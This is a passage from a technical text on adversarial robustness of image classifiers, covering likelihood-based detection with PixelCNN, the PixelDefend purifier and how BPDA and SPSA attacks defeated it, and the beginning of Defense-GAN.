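The detector therefore looks at where an image ranks among the training images. Let $T$ be the number of training images, out of $N$, that are no more probable than the new image $x'$. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{T+1}{N+1}.$$

If $x'$ comes from the same distribution as the training images, it is equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ places in the combined ranking. The probability that it ranks among the $T+1$ least probable images is then $(T+1)/(N+1)$.

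Suppose nine training images score 2.2, 2.5, 2.7, 2.9, 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.7 and 4.1 BPD. A new image at 3.9 is more probable than only one of them, so $T = 1$ and $p = 0.2$. An image at 4.6 gets $p = 0.1$, the lowest possible value with nine training images. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the lowest possible value is 0.00002. An image at 1.5 is more probable than all nine, so it gets $p = 1$, the least suspicious result possible.

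The ranking argument assumes that PixelCNN scores new clean images the way it scores its training images. A model that had memorized its training set would give new clean images p-values that were too low. Song and colleagues found that the p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the assumption holds.

### Results on CIFAR-10, and the problem of harmless noise

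Song and colleagues attacked a ResNet with a budget of 8/255. PixelCNN used no information about the attacks or the classifier, yet it assigned systematically lower probabilities to the attacked images than to clean ones. The test worked best on FGSM and BIM images. It was weaker on images from Carlini and Wagner's attack and from DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and steps toward the nearest boundary. These two attacks make smaller changes, but the p-values of their images were still clearly unevenly distributed.

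The test also flagged images with random noise. When Song and colleagues shifted every pixel value by a random whole number between −8 and 8, 9,874 of the 10,000 test images scored above 4.5 BPD, but the classifier still got 87.3% of them right. Carlini and Wagner's attack cut the classifier's accuracy to 0% and was harder to detect. An image's probability under PixelCNN is therefore a poor predictor of whether the classifier will get it wrong.

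Arithmetic explains the result for noise. The shift takes one of 17 values with equal probability, so describing it takes $\log_2 17 \approx 4.1$ bits. No model can predict random noise, so even a perfect model of the noisy images would need at least about 4.1 bits per value, compared with the 3.0 that PixelCNN needed for clean images.

Song and colleagues respond that tolerance of noise is a property of the network and isn't guaranteed by the data. They describe a classifier that gives images below 4.5 BPD the ResNet's label and images above it a random label. It would get about 90.6% of clean images right but only 11.0% of noisy ones. This shows that a classifier can be accurate on clean data and useless where data are rare. But it doesn't explain why real networks fail on adversarial images, since the same networks accurately classify noisy images that are at least as improbable.

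They also note that PixelCNN readily reveals changes that lower an image's probability, but not changes that raise it. The p-value also misses the latter, because it treats only low probability as suspicious.

### House numbers that score higher than the training data

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that entire datasets unlike the training data can also receive high likelihoods. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10. Glow is a normalizing flow, an invertible network that maps images to simple random noise and so gives an exact density. It averaged 3.46 BPD on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.39 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs not used in training. A PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder also assigned higher likelihood to SVHN. The rank test would therefore give a typical house-number photo a high p-value. *WAIC, but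 Why?* (2018) independently reported the same failure.

The effect is not symmetric, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference. Images of a single constant color had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by the variance of the data. Let $p^*$ be the training distribution, $q$ another distribution with the same mean, and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ and $\Sigma_q$ their covariance matrices. A second-order approximation around the mean $x_0$ gives

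$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2_{x_0} \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big\}.$$

If the log-density curves downward in every direction, as a Gaussian's does, and $q$ varies less than the training data, the result is positive and $q$ scores higher. House-number photos have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images and vary less around them. As the explanation predicts, fading an image toward gray raised its likelihood. But the derivation covers only a restricted version of Glow, so it is only suggestive for PixelCNN.

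More recent work points to simplicity as the common factor. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, ranked CIFAR-10 test images by their likelihood under PixelCNN++, the version that Song and colleagues had adapted. This ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with a ranking by how small each image is when saved as a JPEG. They also trained iGPT, another model that predicts pixels in sequence, on a single complex image. It ranked the test images much as the fully trained iGPT did, with a correlation of at least 0.94. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) found that diffusion models give their highest likelihoods to blurry and cartoon-like images, even though their training data contain no cartoons.

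If likelihood mostly measures simplicity, that would explain both surprises, because noise makes an image harder to compress and house numbers are plainer than animals and trucks. This means that a high likelihood is poor evidence that an image is normal. It does not overturn Song and colleagues' measurements, because an attacker with a budget of 8/255 cannot turn a picture of a frog into a picture of a house number.

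### Typicality and other repairs

A distribution's density can be highest at a point far from nearly all of its samples. In a Gaussian with $d$ dimensions and standard deviation $\sigma$ in each, the density is highest at the mean, but nearly all samples lie about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ away because there is so little volume near the mean. With 3,072 dimensions, that distance is about 55 standard deviations.

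Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore tested whether likelihoods are close to the usual value, and treated unusually high ones as suspicious too. For a batch of $M$ images, they compute

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \Big|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H\Big|,$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training images. They reject the batch if $\hat{\epsilon}$ exceeds a threshold set on clean images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test caught 42% of house-number batches with two images and all batches with ten.

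Larger batches do not help if the two kinds of images have the same distribution of likelihoods. With a PixelCNN trained on pictures of clothing, the test rejected 1% of 25-image batches of letters, fewer than the 5% of clothing batches it rejected by mistake. A classifier also usually has to decide about one image at a time, and an attacker can aim for an average likelihood as easily as for a high one.

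*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) adds a second measurement, the local dimension, which is the number of directions in which the model's distribution spreads out around an image. Suppose a model in three dimensions puts 99.9% of its probability on a square sheet with sides of length 1 and 0.1% on a thread of length 1, both 0.0001 thick. The density at the center of the thread is then about ten times that of the sheet, although the model produces about a thousand times fewer samples there. The paper's detector accepts an image only if both its likelihood and its local dimension are high. It matched or beat the best methods that used the same generative models.

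Other repairs compare the scores of two models or correct for an image's complexity. When Lu, Hao and Chen corrected Glow's scores by JPEG size, the new ranking still had a correlation of 0.96 with JPEG compressibility. A correction can therefore separate two datasets better while still giving simple images higher scores.

Two papers support using likelihood to detect abnormal inputs, but not likelihood computed on pixels. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proves that likelihood is the best possible detector if the abnormal inputs are spread uniformly, but attackers choose their inputs. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) finds that a diffusion model's likelihood performs on par with leading detectors when computed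 on the internal features of a pretrained network. This is encouraging for natural outliers, but a detector based on feature density had already failed against attackers in 2017.

### Attackers who optimize against a density

That detector, which Feinman and colleagues proposed, measures how close an image's features are to those of training images with the same predicted label. Let $\phi(x)$ be the output of the classifier's last hidden layer and $X_t$ the training images with label $t$. The score is

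$$\mathrm{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\Big),$$

and the detector rejects images that score too low. Carlini and Wagner found that it failed on CIFAR-10 even against their ordinary attack, which took no account of it. In 80% of cases, the adversarial image had a higher density than the original.

The detector did catch their ordinary attack on MNIST, so they added a penalty to the attack's objective,

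$$\ell_2(x') = \max\big(-\log \mathrm{KDE}(x') - \epsilon,\ 0\big),$$

with $\epsilon$ set so that the penalty disappears once the image scores higher than half of the training images. The new attack evaded the detector, but the average L2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough that people begin to notice it. An attacker with a separate 5% of the training data, who built their own density estimate from it, did equally well.

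A single step can move an image toward both higher probability under PixelCNN and a different label, even if those two directions are unrelated. If they are at right angles, a diagonal step moves 71% of its length along each. Song and colleagues therefore lacked a good reason to expect that images that fool both PixelCNN and the classifier would be hard to find when they argued that the two directions have little to do with each other.

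In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) later attacked PixelDefend's purifier and classifier together, using a method that needs no gradients. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75% to below 10%. These accuracy figures do not show whether the attacked images were probable under PixelCNN.

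*AdvFlow* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2020) uses a normalizing flow, a type of density model, to generate adversarial images that closely follow the distribution of clean ones. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (2019) describes the opposite attack, in which small changes sharply lower an image's likelihood under Glow. This would let an attacker trigger false alarms.

Researchers still use statistical tests to detect attacks, but mostly on batches of classifier features. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) measure how widely the features of incoming images spread and how they react to random noise, then compare the results with those for clean images. With perturbations limited to 4/255, the test caught nearly every batch of ten attacked images. It also withstood an adaptive attack that they designed. However, it does not classify individual images, and a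 harmless change in the kind of images people submit can cause a false alarm.

### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that, with unlimited computing time, detecting an attack and labeling the attacked image correctly differ in difficulty only by a factor of two in the perturbation budget. Many researchers had assumed that detection was much easier.

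A classifier that can also reject inputs is called robust on an image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Tramèr turns such a classifier into one that never rejects. If the original classifier accepts an input $\hat{x}$, the new one uses its label. Otherwise, the new classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for any input that the original accepts, and uses that input's label.

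This always gives the right label if $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$. The search must find something, because $x$ itself is in range and the detector accepts it. Any input it finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from $x$, and every accepted input within that distance has the correct label. The construction is a kind of purification that uses the set of accepted inputs in place of the data manifold. It is impractical because searching through a neural network's accepted inputs can take an enormous amount of computation. Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ gives a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$, by rejecting any input with a differently labeled point within $\epsilon/2$.

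The theorem is a useful check on detection claims. A CIFAR-10 detector that is 90% robust at a budget of 8/255 would imply a classifier that is 90% robust at 4/255, but the best classifier trained without extra data was only about 79% robust at that budget. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One detector's reported robustness was 75% at an L2 distance of 2.9, while the best classifier's was 30% at half that distance.

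The claims could still be true, since an extremely slow classifier might be more robust than a practical one. But robustness seems to be limited more by data than by computing time, and the construction needs no extra data. Most of the 14 papers had also tested only fixed attacks, as Song and colleagues did with PixelCNN. The robustness figures that come with proofs fit the factor of two well, since the best certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255 and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

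## PixelDefend: moving an image to a more probable one nearby

PixelCNN generally assigns attacked images lower probabilities than clean ones, so a test based on p-values can flag them. Song and colleagues designed PixelDefend to repair these images. It looks for the most probable image in which no color value differs from the input by more than the defense radius $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$, and gives that image to the classifier. The classifier needs no retraining, and the basic version of PixelDefend uses no information about the attack.

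This problem is too large to solve exactly. On CIFAR-10 the radius was 16, which allows up to 33 levels for each of the 3,072 color values, or about $10^{4665}$ candidate images. Song and colleagues first tried L-BFGS-B, a standard gradient-based method for problems with bounded variables. They attacked ten test images with FGSM and ran the method from 100 random starting points for each. Most runs made the image less probable. They attributed this to the ruggedness of PixelCNN's gradients and switched to a method that doesn't use gradients.

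### Rewriting an image one value at a time

PixelCNN predicts each color value from the ones before it, so PixelDefend goes through the image in the same order and rewrites it along the way. For each value it does three things:

1. It lists the allowed levels, from $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$ below the current value to $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$ above it, cut off at 0 and 255.
2. It runs PixelCNN on the values already rewritten and gets a probability for each of the 256 levels.
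3. It replaces the current value with the most probable allowed level.

Suppose the current value is 130 and the radius is 16, so the allowed levels run from 114 to 146. Even if PixelCNN assigns the highest probability to 160, PixelDefend takes the most probable level within the allowed range, say 141. Every later prediction that depends on this value then uses 141 instead of 130. With the same radius, a value of 250 could become anything from 234 to 255.

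PixelDefend is greedy because it picks the most probable level for each value without considering what follows. Suppose 141 has probability 0.20 and 138 has 0.15, but the best choice for the next value has probability 0.10 after 141 and 0.25 after 138. The greedy method picks 141 and gets 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 for the pair, while 138 would have given 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375. In practice, PixelDefend finds a more probable image, but usually not the most probable one. Purified FGSM images were still less probable than clean images. DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack change the image less, and their purified images were barely distinguishable from clean ones by p-value.

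PixelDefend is slow because each prediction depends on the previous ones. By storing and reusing intermediate results, it processed 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second on one GPU, or the whole test set of 10,000 in about 46 minutes.

### Choosing the radius

If the defense radius is at least as large as the attacker's budget, the clean original is among the images PixelDefend may choose. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* therefore recommends setting the two equal. But the defender doesn't know the attacker's budget, so Song and colleagues deliberately chose a radius that was probably too large. With an attack budget of 8 levels and a defense radius of 16, the purified image can differ from the original by up to 24 levels per value.

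A larger radius also gives the input less influence on the result. At a radius of 255, every pixel level is always allowed, and since the procedure has no randomness, it would turn every input into the same image. At smaller radii, images lose only some of their information, but clean images lose it too, because PixelDefend purifies every input. PixelCNN tends to assign higher likelihoods to simple images, so purification probably smooths away some texture that the classifier uses.

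Song and colleagues also tried an adaptive variant that leaves an image alone if it is probable enough. On CIFAR-10, it purified only images above 3.2 bits per dimension, slightly more than the clean average of 3.0. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale clothing images in ten classes, the threshold was 1.8 and the clean average was 2.7, so most clean images were probably still purified.

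The PixelDefend paper sets the adaptive variant's thresholds by checking accuracy under the strongest attack on validation images, and it acknowledges that this variant is therefore no longer independent of the attack. An attacker can also turn the defense off by getting a misclassified image below the threshold, a weakness that the paper's tests could not reveal.

### Results against attacks on the bare classifier

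The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent, with an attack budget of 8/255 and a defense radius of 16. The attacks are oblivious, meaning they were computed against the classifier alone.

| Classifier | PixelDefend | Clean | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary training | no | 92 | 15 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| | yes | 85 | 46 | 46 | 80 | 78 |
| VGG, ordinary training | no | 89 | 46 | 2 | 25 | 0 |
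| | yes | 82 | 62 | 61 | 76 | 79 |
| ResNet trained on FGSM images | no | 91 | 91 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| | yes | 88 | 68 | 69 | 85 | 84 |
| | adaptive | 90 | 70 | 70 | 81 | 80 |
| ResNet trained on BIM images | no | 87 | 52 | 32 | 48 | 42 |

Song and colleagues judge each defense by its lowest accuracy under any of the attacks. PixelDefend raised that figure from 0% to 46% for an ordinary ResNet. The rise "from 32% to 70%" reported in the abstract compares two different networks. The best defense without PixelDefend, a ResNet trained on BIM images, scored 32%, while a ResNet trained on FGSM images and protected by PixelDefend's adaptive variant scored 70%.

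The combination did much better than either of its parts; FGSM training alone left the network at 0%. Song and colleagues suggest that purification leaves some of the attack in the image and that an adversarially trained network tolerates the remainder better. The table fits this explanation, because PixelDefend removed most of the effect of DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which make small changes, while FGSM and BIM, which generally make larger changes within the same budget, did far more damage. The ordinary ResNet with PixelDefend kept 71% accuracy at an attack budget of 2 but dropped to 24% at a budget of 16.

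The 32% is a weak baseline, though. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 47% accuracy at the same perturbation budget under a white-box attack. They trained at the budget they tested, whereas Song and colleagues drew their training budgets at random, mostly below 8.

On Fashion-MNIST, the highest minimum accuracy across attacks without PixelDefend was 76% at an attack budget of 8 and 63% at 25. With PixelDefend, using a defense radius of 32, it was 85% and 84%.

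PixelDefend lowered the ordinary ResNet's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 92% to 85%, nearly doubling the number of errors, although Song and colleagues describe the loss on clean images as slight.

### Why Song and colleagues expected a direct attack to fail

None of these figures shows what happens when the attacker targets PixelDefend and the classifier together. Song and colleagues gave three reasons to think that adversarial examples against the two combined would be hard to find.

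The PixelDefend paper reports a failed attempt to find adversarial examples that fool the classifier and defense together. The attack used a differentiable version of PixelDefend, made by unrolling it (writing out all its successive PixelCNN evaluations as one very deep network), and ran BIM on the whole system. The gradients vanished on the way back through this network, and BIM returned the original images unchanged. The attempt took about ten hours for 100 images.

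The failure of L-BFGS-B also suggested to them that gradients are a poor guide to making an image more probable under PixelCNN, so they argued that an attacker who relies on gradients should struggle too.

Finally, PixelDefend pointed out that PixelCNN and the classifier are trained separately and share no parameters. It argued that the changes that make an image more probable should therefore have little to do with the changes that make the classifier fail, so images that are both probable under PixelCNN and misclassified should be rare. The paper promised to release the code and invited others to attack the defense.

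The first two arguments concern how hard it is to search for adversarial examples with gradients. Neither shows that the examples don't exist.

### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, named this general problem. A defense obfuscates gradients if following the gradient is no longer a useful way to construct an adversarial example. Standard attacks then fail even if adversarial examples are plentiful. They distinguish three causes:

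- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the defense contains a step without a useful derivative, such as rounding, or because it is numerically unstable.
- **Stochastic gradients** change from one run to the next because the defense is random. An attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defense evaluates a network many times in succession.

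PixelDefend has an extreme form of the vanishing gradient problem. It evaluates PixelCNN once for each of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. If each evaluation shrank the gradient by only 10%, the gradient reaching the input would be about $10^{-47}$ times its original size. 32-bit arithmetic rounds a number that small to zero, so an attack that follows the gradient would leave the image unchanged.

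Without Song and colleagues' modification, the algorithm also shatters gradients. In the earlier example, PixelDefend changed 130 to 141. If the input had been 131, the allowed range would have been 115 to 147 and the result would still be 141. A small change in the input doesn't change the output, so the derivative is zero.

Athalye and colleagues list several symptoms of obfuscated gradients. One-step attacks may do better than iterative ones, and attacks with less knowledge of the model may do better than attacks with more. An attack with no limit on the size of the change may succeed less than 100% of the time, even though it could replace the image with a picture of something else. Random sampling may also find adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed.

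PixelDefend's own evaluation showed one of these symptoms. FGSM and BIM images computed without knowledge of PixelDefend reduced the defended ResNet's accuracy from 85% to 46%, while the end-to-end attack, which had full knowledge of the defense, did not fool the network on any of the 100 images. An attacker with full knowledge can always ignore that knowledge and run the simpler attack, so the end-to-end attack must have missed adversarial images that existed.

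### Deriving BPDA

To get around the missing gradient, Athalye and colleagues devised backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Write $g$ for the purifier, $f$ for the classifier and $L$ for the loss. The chain rule splits the gradient of the whole system into two factors:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)), y\big) = J_g(x)^\top \; \nabla_z L\big(f(z), y\big)\Big|_{z = g(x)}.$$

The right-hand factor is the classifier's ordinary gradient, taken at the purified image, and is easy to compute. The difficult factor is $J_g(x)$, the matrix of derivatives of each purified value with respect to each input value.

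A purifier is supposed to return nearly the same picture it received, so $g(x) \approx x$. The function that returns exactly its input has the identity matrix as its derivative. Putting the identity in place of $J_g(x)$ gives

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)), y\big) \approx \nabla_z L\big(f(z), y\big)\Big|_{z = g(x)}.$$

Inside PGD, one step of the attack becomes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_z L(f(z), y)\big|_{z = g(x^t)}\big)\Big).$$

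The attacker purifies the current image with the real PixelDefend, computes how to change the purified image to raise the classifier's loss, and applies that change to the unpurified image. The attacker then moves the result back inside the budget and repeats these steps.

The derivation has a gap, because two functions can have similar values and completely different slopes. Rounding to the nearest ten never moves a number by more than 5, yet its slope is zero almost everywhere. Over a long stretch, such as from 0 to 250, the rounded number rises as much as the original, so its average slope is 1. For an attacker who takes many steps, this average slope can be more useful than the exact slope at a single point. Athalye and colleagues claim only that the approximate gradient, though imperfect, still leads to adversarial examples when averaged over many steps.

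BPDA's approximate gradient often only needs the correct signs. If a defense halves $x_2$ before the classifier $\mathrm{sign}(x_1 - 5x_2)$ from the two-dimensional example, the true gradient of the combined score is $(1, -2.5)$, and BPDA gives $(1, -5)$. PGD uses only the signs, so both gradients produce the same step.

The attacker must still run the real defense on the forward pass, so that each step is computed from the purified image. Using the identity in both directions would mean attacking the bare classifier, and PixelDefend would remove many of the resulting changes. Athalye and colleagues found that approach completely ineffective against PixelDefend.

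The identity is a bad substitute for a defense that changes its input a lot, so the general form of BPDA instead uses any differentiable function that behaves roughly like the defense. For a purifier, the identity is usually good enough. A defender can do little to make it a worse approximation, because changing images more is likely to reduce accuracy on clean ones.

### Two attacks, and about 10% accuracy

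With BPDA, Athalye and colleagues cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Song and colleagues had reported 46% for an ordinary ResNet at that budget. Athalye and colleagues also used an ordinary classifier, which had 95% accuracy on clean images. They replaced the original PixelCNN with a pretrained PixelCNN++ and converted its output to the 256 separate probabilities that the algorithm needs.

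They then put PixelDefend in front of a classifier adversarially trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues, which keeps 47% accuracy at this budget on its own. PixelDefend added no robustness, although combining it with adversarial training had looked like the best way to use it in the oblivious tests. Athalye and colleagues don't report testing the exact combination that had scored 70%, but there is little reason to expect it to be robust, because FGSM training alone had left the network with 0% accuracy under two of the oblivious attacks.

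The attack by Uesato and colleagues supports the result with a different method. They used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which estimates a gradient from the system's outputs alone. The attacker draws a random vector $v$ whose entries are all 1 or −1, moves the image a small distance $\delta$ along $v$ and then the same distance the other way, and compares the losses:

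$$\hat{\nabla} L(x) = \frac{L(x + \delta v) - L(x - \delta v)}{2\delta}\, v.$$

A single estimate is very noisy, so the attacker averages thousands of them before each step. The attack never backpropagates through the defense, so vanishing gradients don't hinder it.

Uesato and colleagues used SPSA with batches of 8,192 images, which PixelDefend, at 3.6 images per second, would need 38 minutes to purify for one step on one image. They therefore attacked a faster version of PixelDefend that they had built themselves, and tested only 100 images. Accuracy fell to about 10%, close to the BPDA result. Because the two groups used different attacks and different versions of PixelDefend, this agreement makes it less likely that either result came from a bad implementation of the defense.

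Uesato and colleagues define a defense's obscurity to an attack as the difference between how robust it looks under that attack and how robust it really is. Their version of PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy against FGSM images computed on the bare classifier, so its obscurity to that attack was at least 65 percentage points.

### What became of the three arguments

The failed end-to-end attack ran into vanishing gradients, which BPDA avoids by never differentiating the purifier. BPDA is also much faster. At 3.6 images per second, purifying 100 images once takes about 28 seconds, so in the ten hours that Song and colleagues spent, BPDA could take nearly 1,300 steps on each image, ignoring the short time needed to run the classifier. Regardless, Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense is no more robust than another just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

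PixelCNN's likelihood is hard to optimize, but this did not hinder the attack, because BPDA uses only the classifier's gradient. PixelDefend itself makes the image more probable each time the attacker runs it.

The difficulty also came at least partly from the form of the model. PixelCNN++ describes the probability of each color value with a smooth curve over brightness. Song and colleagues had replaced the curve with 256 separate probabilities, one per level, so there was no slope between level 130 and level 131 for an optimizer to follow. Uesato and colleagues kept the smooth curves, and plain gradient descent did raise the likelihood, so they used it to build their faster version of PixelDefend.

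The argument from separate training predicted that images both probable and misclassified would be hard to find. Uesato and colleagues looked for them directly, by adding PixelCNN's negative log-likelihood $\ell_{\text{CNN}}$ to the attack's objective:

$$\text{minimize} \quad J(x') + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{CNN}}(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty < \epsilon.$$

Here $J$ is the correct class's score minus the best wrong class's score, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the likelihood. PGD on this objective found images that were misclassified and also more probable than the originals. A detector that rejected everything above 4.68 bits per dimension, with 1% false alarms, had caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD images but caught none of the new ones. Images like these could also fall below the adaptive variant's threshold.

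An attacker can change an image in two unrelated directions at once. Training the generative model separately from the classifier would therefore have protected PixelDefend only if making an image more probable also tended to undo the misclassification.

No one has tested a version of PixelDefend that actually finds the most probable image within the radius. Both attacks exploited the output of its approximate search, and some of the images that fooled the classifier may have been far less probable than the best one available. But nothing in the design ensures that the classifier would label the most probable image correctly.

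### BPDA and later purifiers

The idea of moving an image toward higher density outlived PixelDefend, with better models and without the pixel-by-pixel search. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, trained a network $s$ to estimate the score, which is the gradient of the log-density. Purification then consists of a few steps uphill:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \alpha_{t-1}\, s(x_{t-1}).$$

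Earlier purifiers that climbed an estimated density had typically needed more than 1,000 steps per image.

Yoon and colleagues tested this against an attack that approximates the gradient of the entire purification, and the plain version failed. To remedy this, they added Gaussian noise before purifying and averaged the classifier's output over several noisy runs. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 per color value, about eight times a typical attack budget of 0.031. It is meant to mask the attack, and it also gives the score network the kind of image it was trained to clean. The resulting method resembles denoised smoothing, and they derive a certificate in the same way.

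A defense that uses noise requires a different attack, which combines BPDA with EOT by averaging the approximate gradient over many random draws. *Stochastic Security* (2020), which proposes its own randomized purifier, describes this combination as the strongest known attack on preprocessing defenses and uses it as the main test.

Researchers were still using BPDA in 2026. Hoang and colleagues list CIFAR-10 results for L-infinity attacks using 200 BPDA steps with 20 random draws each. Yoon and colleagues' purifier kept 37.7% accuracy and the diffusion purifier DiffPure kept 42.2%. Both are well above PixelDefend's 9% but below the 47% of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network from 2017. In a separate test with 20 BPDA steps and no averaging, two diffusion purifiers kept 16.8% and 5.0% accuracy.

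Hoang and colleagues' own purifier kept 69.1% accuracy in that test, and 67.9% with 200 steps. It shows the same trade-off as PixelDefend's radius. The setting that gave 69.1% had 85.7% accuracy on clean images, while a gentler setting gave 48.2% in the test and 91.2% on clean images. Like any result from BPDA, the 69.1% is an upper limit on robustness, since a better attack could lower it.

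## Defense-GAN: replacing an image with the nearest one a generator can make

PixelDefend edits the input image, whereas Defense-GAN, which Samangouei and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018, replaces it entirely. Defense-GAN searches for the image closest to the input among all those a generator can make, and gives the classifier only that image. This removes anything the generator can't reproduce, whether it was part of the attack or part of the real picture.

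### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the generator $G$ to counterfeiters and the discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that an image is real, to police. Training adjusts the two in turn, with opposite goals:

$$\min_G \max_D \ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

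Let $p_g$ be the distribution of the generator's images. The best possible discriminator then outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$. For an image three times as likely to come from the data as from the generator, that is 0.75. Putting this back into the formula leaves

$$-\log 4 + 2\, JSD(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g),$$

with the same Jensen-Shannon divergence that MagNet uses to compare predictions. The divergence is zero only if the distributions are equal, so an ideal generator would match the data exactly.

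Real GANs fall short of this. If the generator trains too long without an update to the discriminator, many latent codes produce the same image, and the generator's range covers only part of the data. A GAN also provides no formula for the probability of an image, so a defender cannot search directly for a more probable image the way PixelDefend does.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is a poor training objective when the data and generator distributions do not overlap. Suppose all the data sit at the point 0 and the generator always outputs $\theta$. The divergence is $\log 2$ whether $\theta$ is 5 or 0.01, so it does not reflect that 0.01 is better. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total of mass times distance needed to move one distribution onto the other. In this example it equals $|\theta|$, so it falls steadily as $\theta$ approaches 0.

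*Wasserstein GAN* (2017) turned this distance into a training loss,

$$\min_G \max_D \ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[D(G(z))].$$

Here $D$ is a critic that outputs a score instead of a probability. The score must be limited in how fast it can change between similar images, since otherwise the critic could increase the difference between its average scores for real and generated images without bound. The original method kept every weight of the critic between −0.01 and 0.01, which the paper calls "a clearly terrible way" to impose the limit. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaced this with a penalty on the critic's gradient, and Samangouei and colleagues trained their generator that way, on clean images only.

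### The search

For each input $x$, Defense-GAN does the following:

1. It draws $R$ random latent codes.
2. From each code it takes $L$ gradient steps that bring the generated image closer to the input:
$$z_{l+1} = z_l - \eta_l \nabla_z \|G(z_l) - x\|_2^2.$$
3. It keeps the code $z^*$ whose image is closest to $x$ and gives $G(z^*)$ to the classifier.

The search changes only the code and keeps the generator's weights fixed. It needs several starting codes because the distance has many local minima. A search for a 4 that begins at the code for a 9 may settle on the 9 that looks most like the 4, because every small change to that 9's code makes the match worse.

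The classifier can train on the original images or on their reconstructions. The two versions performed about equally well on MNIST, and the figures below are for classifiers trained on reconstructions.

### What the convergence argument proves

Samangouei and colleagues justify the method with a theorem about clean images, which Kabkab, Samangouei and Chellappa (2018), in *Task-Aware Compressed Sensing with Generative Adversarial Networks*, had proved. If $G_t$ is the generator after $t$ training steps, then

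$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_z \|G_t(z) - x\|_2\Big] = 0.$$

The generator should therefore eventually be able to reproduce almost any clean image. The proof starts from the result of Goodfellow and colleagues that $p_g$ converges to $p_{\text{data}}$ under ideal training. Any image that is reasonably probable in the data then also has positive probability under the generator, so some code produces it. The remaining images are too rare to affect the average.

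Ideal training means that both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator update, and each update improves the loss. Kabkab and colleagues concede that these conditions may be too strict in practice. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs explains that the convergence result holds if training can change the distributions directly, but does not apply to networks, where training changes weights.

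The theorem also does not cover the case Defense-GAN was built for, in which images lie on a low-dimensional manifold. Its proof requires both the data and the generated images to have probability densities over the whole space of pixels. Data on such a manifold has no such density, and neither do the images from a generator whose latent code is shorter than the image, because both sets have zero volume in pixel space.

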